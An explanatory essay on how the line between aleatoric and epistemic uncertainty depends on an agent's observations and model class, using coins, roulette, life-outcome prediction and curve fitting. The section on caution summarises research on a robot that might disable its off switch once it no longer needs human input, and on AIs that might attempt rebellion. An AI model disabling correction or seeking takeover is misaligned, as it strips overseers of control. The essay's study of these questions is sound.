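# How the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model, and moves as agents grow more capable

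## Two kinds of uncertainty, and why designers of cautious agents tell them apart

Researchers who study prediction commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and information or learning could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that a predictor attributes to chance. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, trace the words to the Greek *episteme* (knowledge) and the Latin *alea* (rolling dice). Statisticians and engineers drew the distinction long before machine learning researchers adopted it.

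A coin with an unknown probability of landing heads involves both kinds of uncertainty. After a few hundred tosses, an observer can say with some confidence that the coin lands heads nine times in ten, so little uncertainty about that probability remains. But the next toss is still uncertain, and the observer will mispredict about one toss in ten even after watching a thousand more.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might consider both meanings equally likely, just like the two outcomes of a fair coin toss. But they could look the word up in a dictionary, which wouldn't help them predict the toss.

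### Measuring the two parts

Quantifying the distinction requires a few terms. The conditioning variables, also called features or inputs, are the quantities a predictor receives before it predicts, such as a patient's age and blood pressure for a diagnostic model. The observer of the coin has no inputs, only the record of earlier tosses, which serves as training data. The model class, or hypothesis space, is the set of prediction rules a learner can express. It contains one rule for each possible bias of the coin, or one for each setting of a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Adjustable numbers like these, including the coin's bias, are the model's parameters.

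Entropy is the average surprise of an outcome. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is log₂(1/p), in bits (natural logarithms give nats instead). If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a head carries 0.152 bits of surprise and a tail 3.32 bits. Heads come up nine times as often as tails, so the average is 0.469 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. Variance, the other common measure, is the average squared distance of an outcome from its mean. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) shows that variance is the right measure for a predictor scored by squared error, and entropy for one scored by the surprise of what happens.

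The standard formula divides the entropy of a prediction like this:

total entropy of the prediction = average entropy once the learner knows the parameters + mutual information between the outcome and the parameters

The total uncertainty is the entropy H(Y | x) = E[H(Y | x, θ)] + I(Y; θ | x), where Y is the outcome, x the conditioning variables and θ the parameters. E is an average over parameter values, weighted by how plausible each one is given the data so far. The first term, the average entropy, represents aleatoric uncertainty, since it remains even when the parameters are known. The second term, the mutual information, represents epistemic uncertainty. It is the amount by which learning the parameters would lower the entropy of the outcome, on average. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and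 colleagues, 2017) obtains the epistemic term by subtracting the average entropy, computed with the weights held fixed, from the total.

Suppose a learner knows that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.1 or 0.9 and finds the two equally likely. Averaging them gives heads a probability of 0.5, so the total entropy of a flip is 1 bit. Learning the coin's bias would reduce the entropy to 0.469 bits in either case. Those 0.469 bits are the aleatoric part, and the 0.531 bits removed are the epistemic part.

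The 0.531 bits is also how much one toss reveals about which coin this is. The learner starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin. After the toss, the learner assigns probability 0.9 to one of the two biases, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so the toss has removed 0.531 bits.

| What the learner knows | Probability of heads | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
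| The coin is fair | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bias 0.1 or 0.9, equally likely | 0.5 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Every bias equally likely | 0.5 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| Bias 0.1 or 0.9, after one head | 0.82 | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0.211 |
| Bias 0.1 or 0.9, after two heads | 0.89 | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.030 |

The top three rows all give even odds on the next toss. A single probability therefore hides the difference between knowing that a coin is fair and knowing nothing about it, a point that Hüllermeier and Waegeman make with the same pair of cases. In the bottom two rows the epistemic part shrinks while the aleatoric part stays where it was. (The decline need not be steady: a head followed by a tail puts the learner back at 0.531.)

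The aleatoric figure is constant here only because both candidate coins are equally noisy. When every bias is possible, 0.721 is the learner's current average over those biases, and it would rise towards 1 if the coin proved fair. This is one reason Bickford Smith and colleagues call the formula a poor estimator of the uncertainty that will remain after more data.

Variance can be split the same way. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the coin in the second row has a total variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 is epistemic. Chance therefore accounts for 47% of the coin's uncertainty when measured by entropy, but 36% when measured by variance.

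### The definition by reducibility

The textbook definition separates the two kinds of uncertainty by whether learning can remove them. Kendall and Gal gave its best-known statement in machine learning in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), where they wrote that epistemic uncertainty "can be explained away given enough data". They described aleatoric uncertainty as capturing noise in the observations, such as sensor or motion noise, which collecting more data does not reduce.

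Kendall and Gal trained networks to label each pixel of an image or to estimate its distance from the camera. For distance, the network outputs an estimate ŷ and a variance σ² for each pixel, and training minimises ½(y − ŷ)²/σ² + ½ log σ², where y is the true distance. A large σ² shrinks the error term but increases the log term, so high variance lowers the loss only where errors are large. The network learns σ² from its own errors, without labels for noise, so the "noise" includes any error that this network fails to remove given these images. In their street scenes, aleatoric uncertainty was high at the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera.

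Hüllermeier and Waegeman define the two kinds more precisely. Even a predictor that knows the true probability of every outcome, given the features, usually can't tell which outcome will occur, and this remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty arises when a learner may have those probabilities wrong. It may not yet have found the most accurate predictor in its model class, a problem that more data helps with. The class may also contain no predictor that matches the true probabilities, in which case the learner needs a different class.

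A version of this division also applies to language models, which predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. A model's training loss is the average negative log of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) splits this loss into the entropy of the next token given the preceding text, which does not depend on the model, and a penalty that is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The paper identifies the entropy with aleatoric uncertainty. It identifies the penalty with epistemic uncertainty if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the frequencies.

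Nine years later, the definition by reducibility is still the default. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates it with a fair coin, for which no added context or training data would improve on a prediction of 50%. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as unavoidable even with infinite data. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) combines the definition with the entropy formula, which Bickford Smith and colleagues consider the most widely used mathematical version of the distinction.

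Some recent papers qualify the distinction. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, repeats it but calls it too crude. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, says only that aleatoric uncertainty is "sometimes seen as" irreducible, because in practice one can reduce it by measuring additional features. Kendall and Gal's poster for their 2017 paper similarly says that greater sensor precision can explain away aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a better camera removes some of the noise that would remain after taking more pictures with the same camera.

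### Caution from ignorance and caution from noise

An agent that must act at once may not need the distinction. A bettor who has to call the next toss faces even odds with either a fair coin or the coin whose bias is 0.1 or 0.9, and should stake the same amount on both. The distinction starts to matter when the agent can wait, decline or investigate first. One trial toss of the unknown coin lets the bettor call the next toss correctly 82% of the time, while a trial toss of the fair coin leaves the chance at 50%.

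Depeweg and colleagues measured such a gain in data collection. Over 150 rounds, they selected the next inputs to label using either the epistemic part of their network's uncertainty or the total. On a simulated system whose noise varied in both size and shape, using the epistemic part gave an average test log-likelihood (higher is better) of 1.18, compared with 0.57 for the total. On another problem, where both measures favoured much the same inputs, the choice of measure made almost no difference.

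Designers of cautious agents use the distinction in a similar way. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, proposes agents that recognise when they are uncertain or in unfamiliar conditions and then ask for help or take a safe fallback action. The hope is often to reduce the uncertainty before making an irreparable error. When the uncertainty is irreducible, "such as a coin flip", waiting teaches the agent nothing, and Plaut argues that it should leave the risky decision to a supervisor. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving agent that requests expert advice when its uncertainty is high. The epistemic part of that uncertainty falls as the agent gathers more varied experience.

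Caution that comes from ignorance therefore fades as an agent learns, and in ordinary engineering it should, because a system that has learned a region well has less reason to interrupt itself there. *SEVI* (2026), a method for safe reinforcement learning in the physical world, triggers its recovery behaviour by epistemic uncertainty alone. The paper compares versions of the uncertainty estimator trained with 10%, 50% and 100% of the data covering one region of states and actions, testing each on the same 50 recorded runs leading up to a point where the system got stuck. Estimators trained with more data from that region had lower epistemic uncertainty there.

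Fading caution is less welcome when the caution is a safeguard against the agent itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a robot with an off switch that a human can press. The robot has an incentive to accept correction because it is uncertain about its own utility function, which measures how good each outcome is. In the model, the human is the only source of information about that function. The paper acknowledges that if other sources were available, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. An agent that knew everything relevant about its objective would no longer have this reason to defer.

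Noise seems to be a more lasting reason for caution than epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal observed that large datasets remove most epistemic uncertainty, leaving mainly aleatoric uncertainty to model. A risk-averse agent, which accepts a lower average outcome in exchange for less spread, still has a reason to hold back if the outcome remains uncertain after all the learning is done.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) describes a small driving task in which the agent's reason for caution shifts from epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty when it has more data. A short route across three hazardous cells has a better average outcome than a long detour, but about 27% of drives along it end in a crash. The agent plans from a fixed dataset. With few observations of each hazardous cell, it considers every crash probability that fits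 them reasonably well, and avoids the short route because some of those probabilities are high. With many observations, the range narrows around the true probability, but the agent still takes the detour because its objective puts extra weight on the worst outcomes.

This agent never crashed, however many observations it had. A second agent with the same objective used a single best estimate of the danger. As long as its data contained no crashes, that estimate was zero, and the agent drove into the hazard. The well-informed agent would stay cautious however much more data of the same kind it received, because that data could only confirm the crash probability. But the task generates crashes at random, so no agent in this experiment could learn to predict them.

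Risk aversion is already part of proposals for much more powerful systems. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to prefer, for example, a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100. A misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, would then take a modest, reliable payment over a gamble on rebellion. This protection depends on how likely the AI thinks a rebellion is to succeed, and Forethought accepts that it would not hold for an AI powerful enough to be nearly certain of success.

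Noise may be irreducible only relative to what a predictor can observe, represent and compute. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply this idea to the coin toss, which someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict better than chance. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty that moves with the inputs, the outputs, the model class and the distribution of the data. If noise is relative in this way, a more capable agent may find learnable structure where a weaker one found chance, and caution that rested on the noise could then fade too.

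## Noise relative to what the agent can observe

### What one more variable can remove

A predictor that knows X and then also learns Z faces, on average, no more noise than before. The noise that remains given X is the conditional entropy H(Y | X), which is the entropy of Y for each value of X, averaged over those values. Learning Z as well lowers it by the following amount:

H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z) = I(Y; Z | X)

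The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning Z reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already knows X. It can't be negative. The cases that share a value of X are a mixture of groups, one for each value of Z. Mixing groups can make outcomes harder to predict, as with the coin whose bias was either 0.1 or 0.9, but it can't make them easier to predict on average. Sorting the cases by Z undoes the mixing, so average variance can't rise either. The conditional mutual information is zero only if Z makes no difference to the probabilities of Y for someone who knows X.

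The exclusive-or is an extreme case. Let A and B be independent fair bits, and let Y be 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. For a predictor that observes only A, Y is as random as a fair coin flip, no matter how many examples it has seen, because B is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the predictor also observes B, no noise remains, because A and B together determine Y.

| What the predictor observes | Noise left in Y (bits) |
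|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| A, and B with a 10% error rate | 0.469 |
| A, and B with a 1% error rate | 0.081 |
| A and B | 0 |

Neither A nor B alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it, so an agent that screened variables one at a time would discard both. Suppose instead that Y is 1 if ten independent fair bits contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A predictor that sees any nine of the bits still has a full bit of noise, and seeing the tenth removes it all. So noise need not fall gradually as an agent measures more, and a long series of useless measurements is only weak evidence that the remaining noise is due to chance.

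The 10% error rate in the table leaves the same amount of noise as a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. A predictor couldn't tell from the data alone whether the noise comes from the instrument or the process. A second instrument could help, since three readings of B with independent errors would leave 0.138 bits. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Classification with Noise in Discrete Inputs* (Kheirandish, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats measurement error as epistemic if repeated measurements reduce it and as aleatoric otherwise.

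### More variables also require more data

Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the effect of an extra variable with two classes of points that overlap along a single feature. Where they overlap, that feature isn't enough to determine a point's class. Adding a second feature places the points in a plane, where a line separates the classes completely.

Suppose two equally common bird species have wing lengths spread evenly over 10–12 cm in one and 11–13 cm in the other. Half of all birds fall between 11 and 12 cm, where both species are equally likely, so the average noise is 0.5 bits. If bill length separates the species within that range, also measuring bill length reduces the noise to zero.

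But Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that more features generally increase epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. The exclusive-or shows how aleatoric uncertainty can become epistemic. Take a learner that sees A and B and knows that they determine Y, but considers all 16 possible rules equally likely. Before it has any data, it has 1 bit of uncertainty about Y, the same as a predictor that sees only A, but all of that uncertainty is epistemic. Each time the learner sees a new combination of A and B, it learns the value of Y for that combination, and after ten random examples an average of only 0.056 bits of uncertainty is left. With ten input bits instead of two, there are 1,024 combinations. After 1,000 random examples, the learner would still not have seen about 38% of them, which leaves 0.38 bits.

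An agent with better instruments may therefore predict no better until it has learned how to use their measurements. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that neither aleatoric nor epistemic uncertainty is absolute, since changing the features can turn one into the other.

Whether uncertainty is called aleatoric or epistemic can even depend on what a researcher counts as one observation. *JUCAL* gives the example of hospital patients who are measured repeatedly. Measuring them more often removes some uncertainty. That uncertainty is aleatoric if each patient is one observation, because the extra measurements are then new features, and epistemic if each measurement is an observation, because they are then more data. The paper also notes that some researchers use the terms differently and call uncertainty epistemic whenever additional features could remove it.

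### Why noise can rise in a particular case

The entropy result holds on average, but learning a new variable can make a particular case less predictable. *JUCAL* describes a model that uses only price and floor area to predict whether homes will sell within a month. Many homes with the same price and area have different outcomes, and adding the location would explain much of that variation. But a sale looks almost impossible for a 1,000-square-foot apartment listed for $10 million, so there is very little noise given those two features. If the model then learns that the apartment is a penthouse on Park Avenue, the probability of a sale might rise close to one half, where noise is greatest.

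An invented example shows how this fits with a falling average. Suppose 2% of the listings in some price and size range sell within a month, which gives an entropy of 0.141 bits. A new variable marks 1% of these listings as penthouses, and half of those sell within a month.

| Listings | Share of listings | Share that sell | Noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before the new variable | 100% | 2% | 0.141 |
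| Penthouses | 1% | 50% | 1 |
| All others | 99% | 1.5% | 0.113 |
| Average with the new variable | 100% | 2% | 0.122 |

The noise has risen sevenfold for penthouses and fallen slightly for the other 99% of listings, which are so numerous that the average has fallen too. The earlier forecast of 2% was correct for the listings as a whole but badly wrong for penthouses, which the predictor could not distinguish from other listings. An agent that learns more about its situation may therefore discover that an outcome it considered nearly certain is close to a coin toss.

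### Coins and roulette wheels

A coin toss has much the same structure as the exclusive-or. The coin lands with its starting face up if it makes an even number of half-turns, and with the other face up if the number is odd. If the starting face is random, someone who knows only the number of half-turns learns nothing about whether the result is heads. Someone who knows only the starting face learns almost nothing, but the two facts together determine the result.

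The statistician Persi Diaconis had Harvard engineers build a mechanical coin flipper and found that a coin launched in exactly the same way lands the same way, according to Texas Public Radio's *the not so random coin toss* (2004). The Mathematical Association of America (2009) reported that such a machine could make every toss come out heads. This shows that the mechanism itself adds little or no randomness, but not that anyone can predict a human toss, since fixing a launch is easier than measuring one that varies.

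For human tosses, the evidence concerns a much cruder variable, the side that starts facing up. In 2007 Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery published a model in which a tossed coin wobbles and so spends slightly more of its flight with that side up. From high-speed recordings of 27 tosses, they estimated that a coin lands on its starting side about 51% of the time. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, tested this prediction with 48 people and 350,757 tosses. The coins landed on the starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%, and came up heads 50.0% of the time.

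Earlier experimenters could not have found this bias, however many tosses they made. The statistician Karl Pearson tossed a coin 24,000 times and the mathematician John Kerrich 10,000 times, but Bartoš and colleagues point out that records of this kind don't include which side the coin started on. Without that information, a toss can't be distinguished from a fair one.

Knowing which side a coin starts on removes only about 0.0002 bits of the 1 bit of noise, but a gambler could still profit from it. Using a model that allows for differences between people, Bartoš and colleagues put the overall probability of landing on the starting side at 51.0%, and they calculate that knowing the starting side would earn $19 on average over 1,000 one-dollar bets. Knowing who is tossing also helps. One person's coins landed on the starting side in 60.1% of 2,800 tosses, which would lower the noise to 0.970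 bits if the tendency were stable. It probably isn't, because the bias shrank with practice, and Bartoš and colleagues suggest that about 10,000 tosses might nearly eliminate it. The participants also knew the hypothesis, so some could have influenced their results, although Bartoš and colleagues consider this unlikely.

Roulette gives a gambler more to measure, because casinos traditionally accept bets for some time after the ball starts moving. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used a simpler wheel, without a ball, as an example of chance, and assumed that the differences in speed that decide the result were too small to measure. Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, describe how later gamblers tried to measure the motion. In the late 1970s, a group of physicists took a computer hidden in a shoe to Las Vegas casinos.

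Small and Tse's method relies on the fact that, on a level wheel, the ball always leaves the outer rim at the same speed. Timing a few revolutions of the ball and the wheel is therefore enough to estimate when the ball will hit the metal deflectors on its way down and which part of the wheel will be underneath. With hand timing, Small and Tse predicted the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 trials. That success rate would give an expected return of +18%, compared with −2.7% for a random bet.

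With only 22 trials, a guesser who is right 18 times in 37 would be right 13 or more times about 22% of the time. The stronger evidence comes from 700 trials with a camera mounted above the wheel. Compared with what chance would explain, the predicted pocket came up more often and a pocket about a quarter of a turn before it came up less often. But for 30 of the 37 pockets, the frequencies were within the range expected of a random process. Small and Tse predict only the motion up to the deflectors and treat the bouncing afterwards as random, so better measurement removed some of the noise but left most of it.

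A small reduction in noise can still change what a gambler should do. The result of a fair roulette spin has 5.2 bits of entropy. A gambler who really could name the correct half of the wheel 13 times in 22 would remove only about 0.02 bits, but that would be enough to make a losing bet profitable.

### Predicting life outcomes

Measurement has been less successful at predicting people's lives. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) invited researchers to predict six outcomes for families with a 15-year-old child, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The data included 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The researchers also received the outcomes for half of the families, to train their models. In all, 160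 teams submitted valid predictions.

Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions by R² on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. A score of 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone, and a score of 1 is perfect. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. (Scores for the yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare with each other, as *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes, because 6% of families faced eviction while 21% of caregivers were laid off.)

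These scores alone don't reveal whether the outcomes were noisy given the variables or whether the teams failed to learn the patterns in them. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate the two possibilities with an equation for the expected squared error:

expected squared error = average variance of Y given X + average squared gap between the prediction and the true mean of Y given X

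They call the first term irreducible error and the second learning error. Irreducible error depends only on the features and the outcome, so a better algorithm can't lower it, but a different set of features can. Learning error includes any error from information in the features that the algorithms missed.

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the survey had left out. They deliberately included many whose children had done much better or worse than the most accurate algorithm predicted. Grades ran from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

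| Child | Predicted grades | Actual grades | What the variables missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | That term he attended online school from the basement, where he often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour got her ready for school each morning, and relatives supported her and her mother |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her relationship with her mother was far worse than "not very close", the lowest answer available |

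Charles's case involves an event after age nine, when the survey data used for prediction ended. The survey could have included questions about the people who helped Lola, but it didn't. In Hennessey's case, it included the right question, but the question was too coarse.

Such explanations come after the fact, and a plausible story about one child doesn't show that the missing variable would improve predictions in general. Other children may have played games in the basement and kept their grades up. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a small set of additional variables that they think would have greatly improved accuracy. Any missing information may be spread over many circumstances that each matter to only a few children.

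Learning error remains a rival explanation. Salganik and colleagues found that the size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method, and that the submissions differed less from one another than the best one did from the truth. We would expect both results if the variables lacked the necessary information. But all the teams learned from the same 2,121 families, too few to estimate the effects of thousands of variables, so they may have missed the same patterns.

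Government records are one way to test these explanations because they can cover many more people than a survey. Lundberg and colleagues cite a model by Savcisens and colleagues that makes predictions from sequences of life events. More cases would reduce learning error without changing irreducible error, while more features would reduce irreducible error but might increase learning error. The features in government records may be less useful than those in a survey designed for research, so Lundberg and colleagues regard the records' predictive value as an open empirical question.

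### Which variables count

If a predictor can condition on any variable, it can condition on the outcome itself, and H(Y | Y) is zero for every Y, including the result of a fair coin flip or any truly random process. Someone could therefore object that the claim that noise is relative to the observed variables is trivial, because conditioning on some variable always removes the noise.

The obvious reply is to count only variables that the agent can have before it must decide. Lundberg and colleagues define a prediction task so that the outcome must come after all the features. One girl in their study, Bella, began to struggle at school after her father died unexpectedly. His death may explain her grades, but it happened after she was nine, so none of the algorithms could use it.

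Timing alone can determine whether a variable is useful for a prediction. A gambler can use the speed of a roulette ball because the casino still accepts bets after the launch. If betting closed before the launch, measuring the speed with a camera would not help. Kheirandish and colleagues describe a medical example, predicting whether treatment will cure a patient's tuberculosis. A laboratory culture detects the disease more reliably than a quick smear test but takes about eight weeks. Researchers who train a model on past records have the culture results, but a doctor who needs a prediction today usually doesn't. The accuracy of a model that relies on those results would overstate how predictable the outcome is for the doctor.

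The entropy result also applies as time passes. An agent that keeps its records gains variables as it waits, so the average noise cannot rise, and it reaches zero when the agent sees the outcome. The objection describes this end point. For an agent that must act earlier, the noise depends on how much it can learn from its instruments by then. This differs between agents and is often measurable, as the roulette experiments show, although in chaotic systems the precision needed for an early prediction may be unattainable.

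Agents can sometimes postpone the decision, but waiting has a downside. The doctor could wait for the culture result, but that would delay treatment decisions. Kheirandish and colleagues present five patients as illustrations, and for two of them the culture results did not improve the prediction at any follow-up.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers of probability call a closely related difficulty the reference class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes, and an outcome may be common in one class and rare in another. The $10 million apartment in the invented example is both a small, very expensive home and a Park Avenue penthouse. In that example, 2% of the first class sell within a month and 50% of the second. If the probability of a sale is a frequency, the apartment has no definite probability of selling, and no definite amount of noise, until someone chooses a class.

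What counts as noise depends on which variables a predictor conditions on. Lundberg and colleagues call people "observationally identical" if they have the same values on every chosen feature. The best prediction for each person is then the average outcome in that group, and the variation within the group is the irreducible error. Adding a feature splits the group, which can change a person's probability even though the person hasn't changed.

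The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available. This advice balances noise against ignorance, because narrower classes contain less noise on average but fewer cases to learn from. If each of the 12,942 survey variables had only two possible values, they would define 2^12,942 classes, many more than the number of people who have ever lived. With 2,121 children, almost every class would be empty, and a class with one child would have no internal variation but would be very little help in predicting the next child's outcome.

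Another philosopher, Wesley Salmon, argued that we can stop dividing a class once it is homogeneous, meaning that no further relevant property would split it into groups with different probabilities. In entropy terms, a predictor that knows X has reached such a class when I(Y; Z | X) is zero for every admissible Z, including combinations of variables. This is hard to check because variables may be informative only in combination. In the exclusive-or example, sorting the cases by A alone or by B alone leaves the probabilities at one half, so a researcher who tried each in turn might conclude that the class is homogeneous. Sorting by both produces four groups with no noise.

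## Noise relative to what the agent can represent

A predictor may observe every relevant variable and still treat predictable variation as random, because its model class does not include the rule that links those variables to the outcome. If it becomes able to represent a better rule, the apparent noise can fall without any new measurement.

### Where excess error comes from

For a given set of inputs, the best possible predictor knows the true probability of every outcome. The error it still makes is the noise given the inputs. A trained model normally does worse, and Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divide the excess into three parts:

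excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error is the gap between the best possible predictor and the best-in-class predictor, which is the most accurate rule in the model class. Estimation error arises because the learner has only a sample of cases, and the rule that fits the sample best is usually not the best rule for new cases. Optimisation error arises because training may stop before it finds the rule that fits the sample best. If R(f) is the expected error of a rule f on new cases, the split is

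R(f̂) − R(f\*) = [R(f_C) − R(f\*)] + [R(f_n) − R(f_C)] + [R(f̂) − R(f_n)]

where f\* is the best possible predictor, f_C the best in class, f_n the best fit to the n training examples, and f̂ the rule that training returns. The learning error of Lundberg and colleagues is the sum of these three parts.

More data lowers estimation error. A larger model class lowers approximation error but raises estimation error, because the same sample has to single out one rule from many more. Longer training usually lowers optimisation error. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a 2026 survey, still analyses neural networks in these terms and describes approximation error as the limitation that the model class imposes.

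Suppose a learner has unlimited data and trains perfectly, but can only use predictors from a fixed class. Estimation and optimisation error disappear, but approximation error remains, and the learner observes only the sum of that error and the noise given the inputs. More data of the same kind doesn't lower the sum, so all of it counts as aleatoric by the textbook test. The entropy formula gives the same result, because once the learner has settled on the best predictor in its class, learning the parameters would give it no further information. The epistemic term is therefore zero, and all the remaining uncertainty falls under the aleatoric term.

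### A straight line through a curve

Suppose x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and y equals x² plus noise with a variance of 0.01. The best straight line through these points is flat, because the curve falls on the left as much as it rises on the right. Its height is 1/3, the average of x². The variance of x² is 1/5 − 1/9, or about 0.089, so the line leaves a variance of about 0.099 once the noise is added. A quadratic can match the curve, so it leaves only the noise variance of 0.01. About nine-tenths of the variance that a linear learner treats as noise therefore comes from the curve, which a straight line can't represent.

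Although x determines y almost completely, a flat line also implies that x is useless for predicting y. An agent that kept only variables linearly correlated with the outcome would discard x.

Other model classes leave different amounts of noise. A step function, for example, divides the range of x into equal intervals and predicts a constant in each.

| Model class | Variance left with unlimited data |
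|---|---|
| Constants | 0.099 |
| Straight lines | 0.099 |
| Step functions with 4 steps | 0.036 |
| Step functions with 8 steps | 0.017 |
| Step functions with 16 steps | 0.012 |
| Quadratics | 0.010 |
| Polynomials of any higher degree | 0.010 |

Moving from constants to straight lines does not reduce the excess, but moving to quadratics removes all of it. With step functions, the excess declines gradually. No class gets below 0.01, because that noise depends on the inputs.

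More data hardly helps the linear learner. Its estimation error is roughly 0.01 with 30 examples and 0.0001 with 3,000, but its approximation error is 0.089 in both cases. A safety margin of two standard deviations would be 0.63 on either side of its prediction, compared with only 0.2 for a quadratic learner with the same sensor.

A designer could also help the linear learner by giving it x² as a second input. Since x² can be computed from x, it adds no information about y (the conditional mutual information between y and x² given x is zero). A learner that can represent any rule would gain nothing from this input, but for one restricted to linear rules, it removes 90% of the apparent noise. Whether an agent lacks a variable or lacks the means to use the variables it has can therefore depend partly on how someone describes the agent.

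### Two usages of "aleatoric"

*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) also uses the example of fitting a line to quadratic data, to show that researchers use "aleatoric" in two conflicting ways. Some use it for all the uncertainty that the best predictor in the model class still has, while others use it only for uncertainty that no model using the same inputs could remove.

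If aleatoric uncertainty means the error left by the best model in the learner's class, it is 0.099 in the example for a linear learner and 0.01 for a quadratic one. If it means noise given the inputs, it is 0.01 for both, and the linear learner also has 0.089 of epistemic uncertainty that more data will not reduce.

The within-class usage follows from some researchers' requirement that epistemic uncertainty vanish as the sample grows without limit. Approximation error doesn't vanish, so on this view it has to be aleatoric. Kirchhof and colleagues repeat Hüllermeier and Waegeman's objection that choosing a stronger model class can also reduce uncertainty. Many methods compute epistemic uncertainty by subtracting the aleatoric part from the total, so changing one definition changes the other.

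A learner can estimate the noise within its class by measuring its error on new cases once more data has stopped helping, but this estimate is little guide to how well a different learner could do. The noise given the inputs is the same for every learner with those inputs, but usually nobody knows it, because knowing it would require the best possible predictor. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that a practitioner who confuses the two may label uncertainty aleatoric, decide it isn't worth trying to reduce, and miss the improvement that a richer class would bring.

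### Adding capacity in experiments

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, varied the model class on a problem whose true probabilities they had chosen, so they could calculate the noise exactly. Each case had two inputs, x₁ and x₂, drawn from a bell curve, and a yes-or-no label. The log-odds of a yes were 3 sin 2x₁ + 2x₂ − ½x₁x₂, so the boundary between the regions where yes and no are more likely is curved.

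They compared each trained model's predictions with the true probabilities in two ways. The uncertainty gap is the average entropy of the predictions minus that of the true probabilities, so it is positive when the model is too uncertain and negative when it is overconfident. Their second measure, grounding, is how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when the two match.

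One experiment compared logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, with a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Both were trained on samples of increasing size, with 100 repetitions at each size. With few examples, the network was overconfident and far from the truth. More data made it more uncertain, until its uncertainty matched the real noise. Logistic regression converged to a level of uncertainty above the real noise, and more data couldn't bring it down.

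In the second experiment, Alamri and colleagues varied the width of the network's two hidden layers from 1 unit to 64. With 20,000 training examples, the predictions of networks of width 1 and 2 were far from the truth and too uncertain. Both problems disappeared as the width grew. The narrow networks' extra uncertainty came from the networks themselves, but under the usual definition it would have counted as noise in the data, because more data did not remove it.

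With only 200 examples, greater width also lowered the models' uncertainty, but the wide networks could almost memorise their training data and became overconfident. Predictions were closest to the true probabilities at an intermediate width. Trained on the same 200 examples, a network of width 2 was too uncertain and one of width 64 was too certain, and both ended up equally far from the true probabilities.

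A drop in an agent's apparent noise can mean that it has found structure or that it has overfit its training data, and its confidence looks the same in both cases. Only outcomes it has not trained on can show which has happened. The experiments used an artificial problem with two inputs, and in most real problems nobody can calculate the uncertainty gap. But the mechanism does not depend on the details of the artificial problem, and the example of the line and the quadratic shows the first half of it without simulation.

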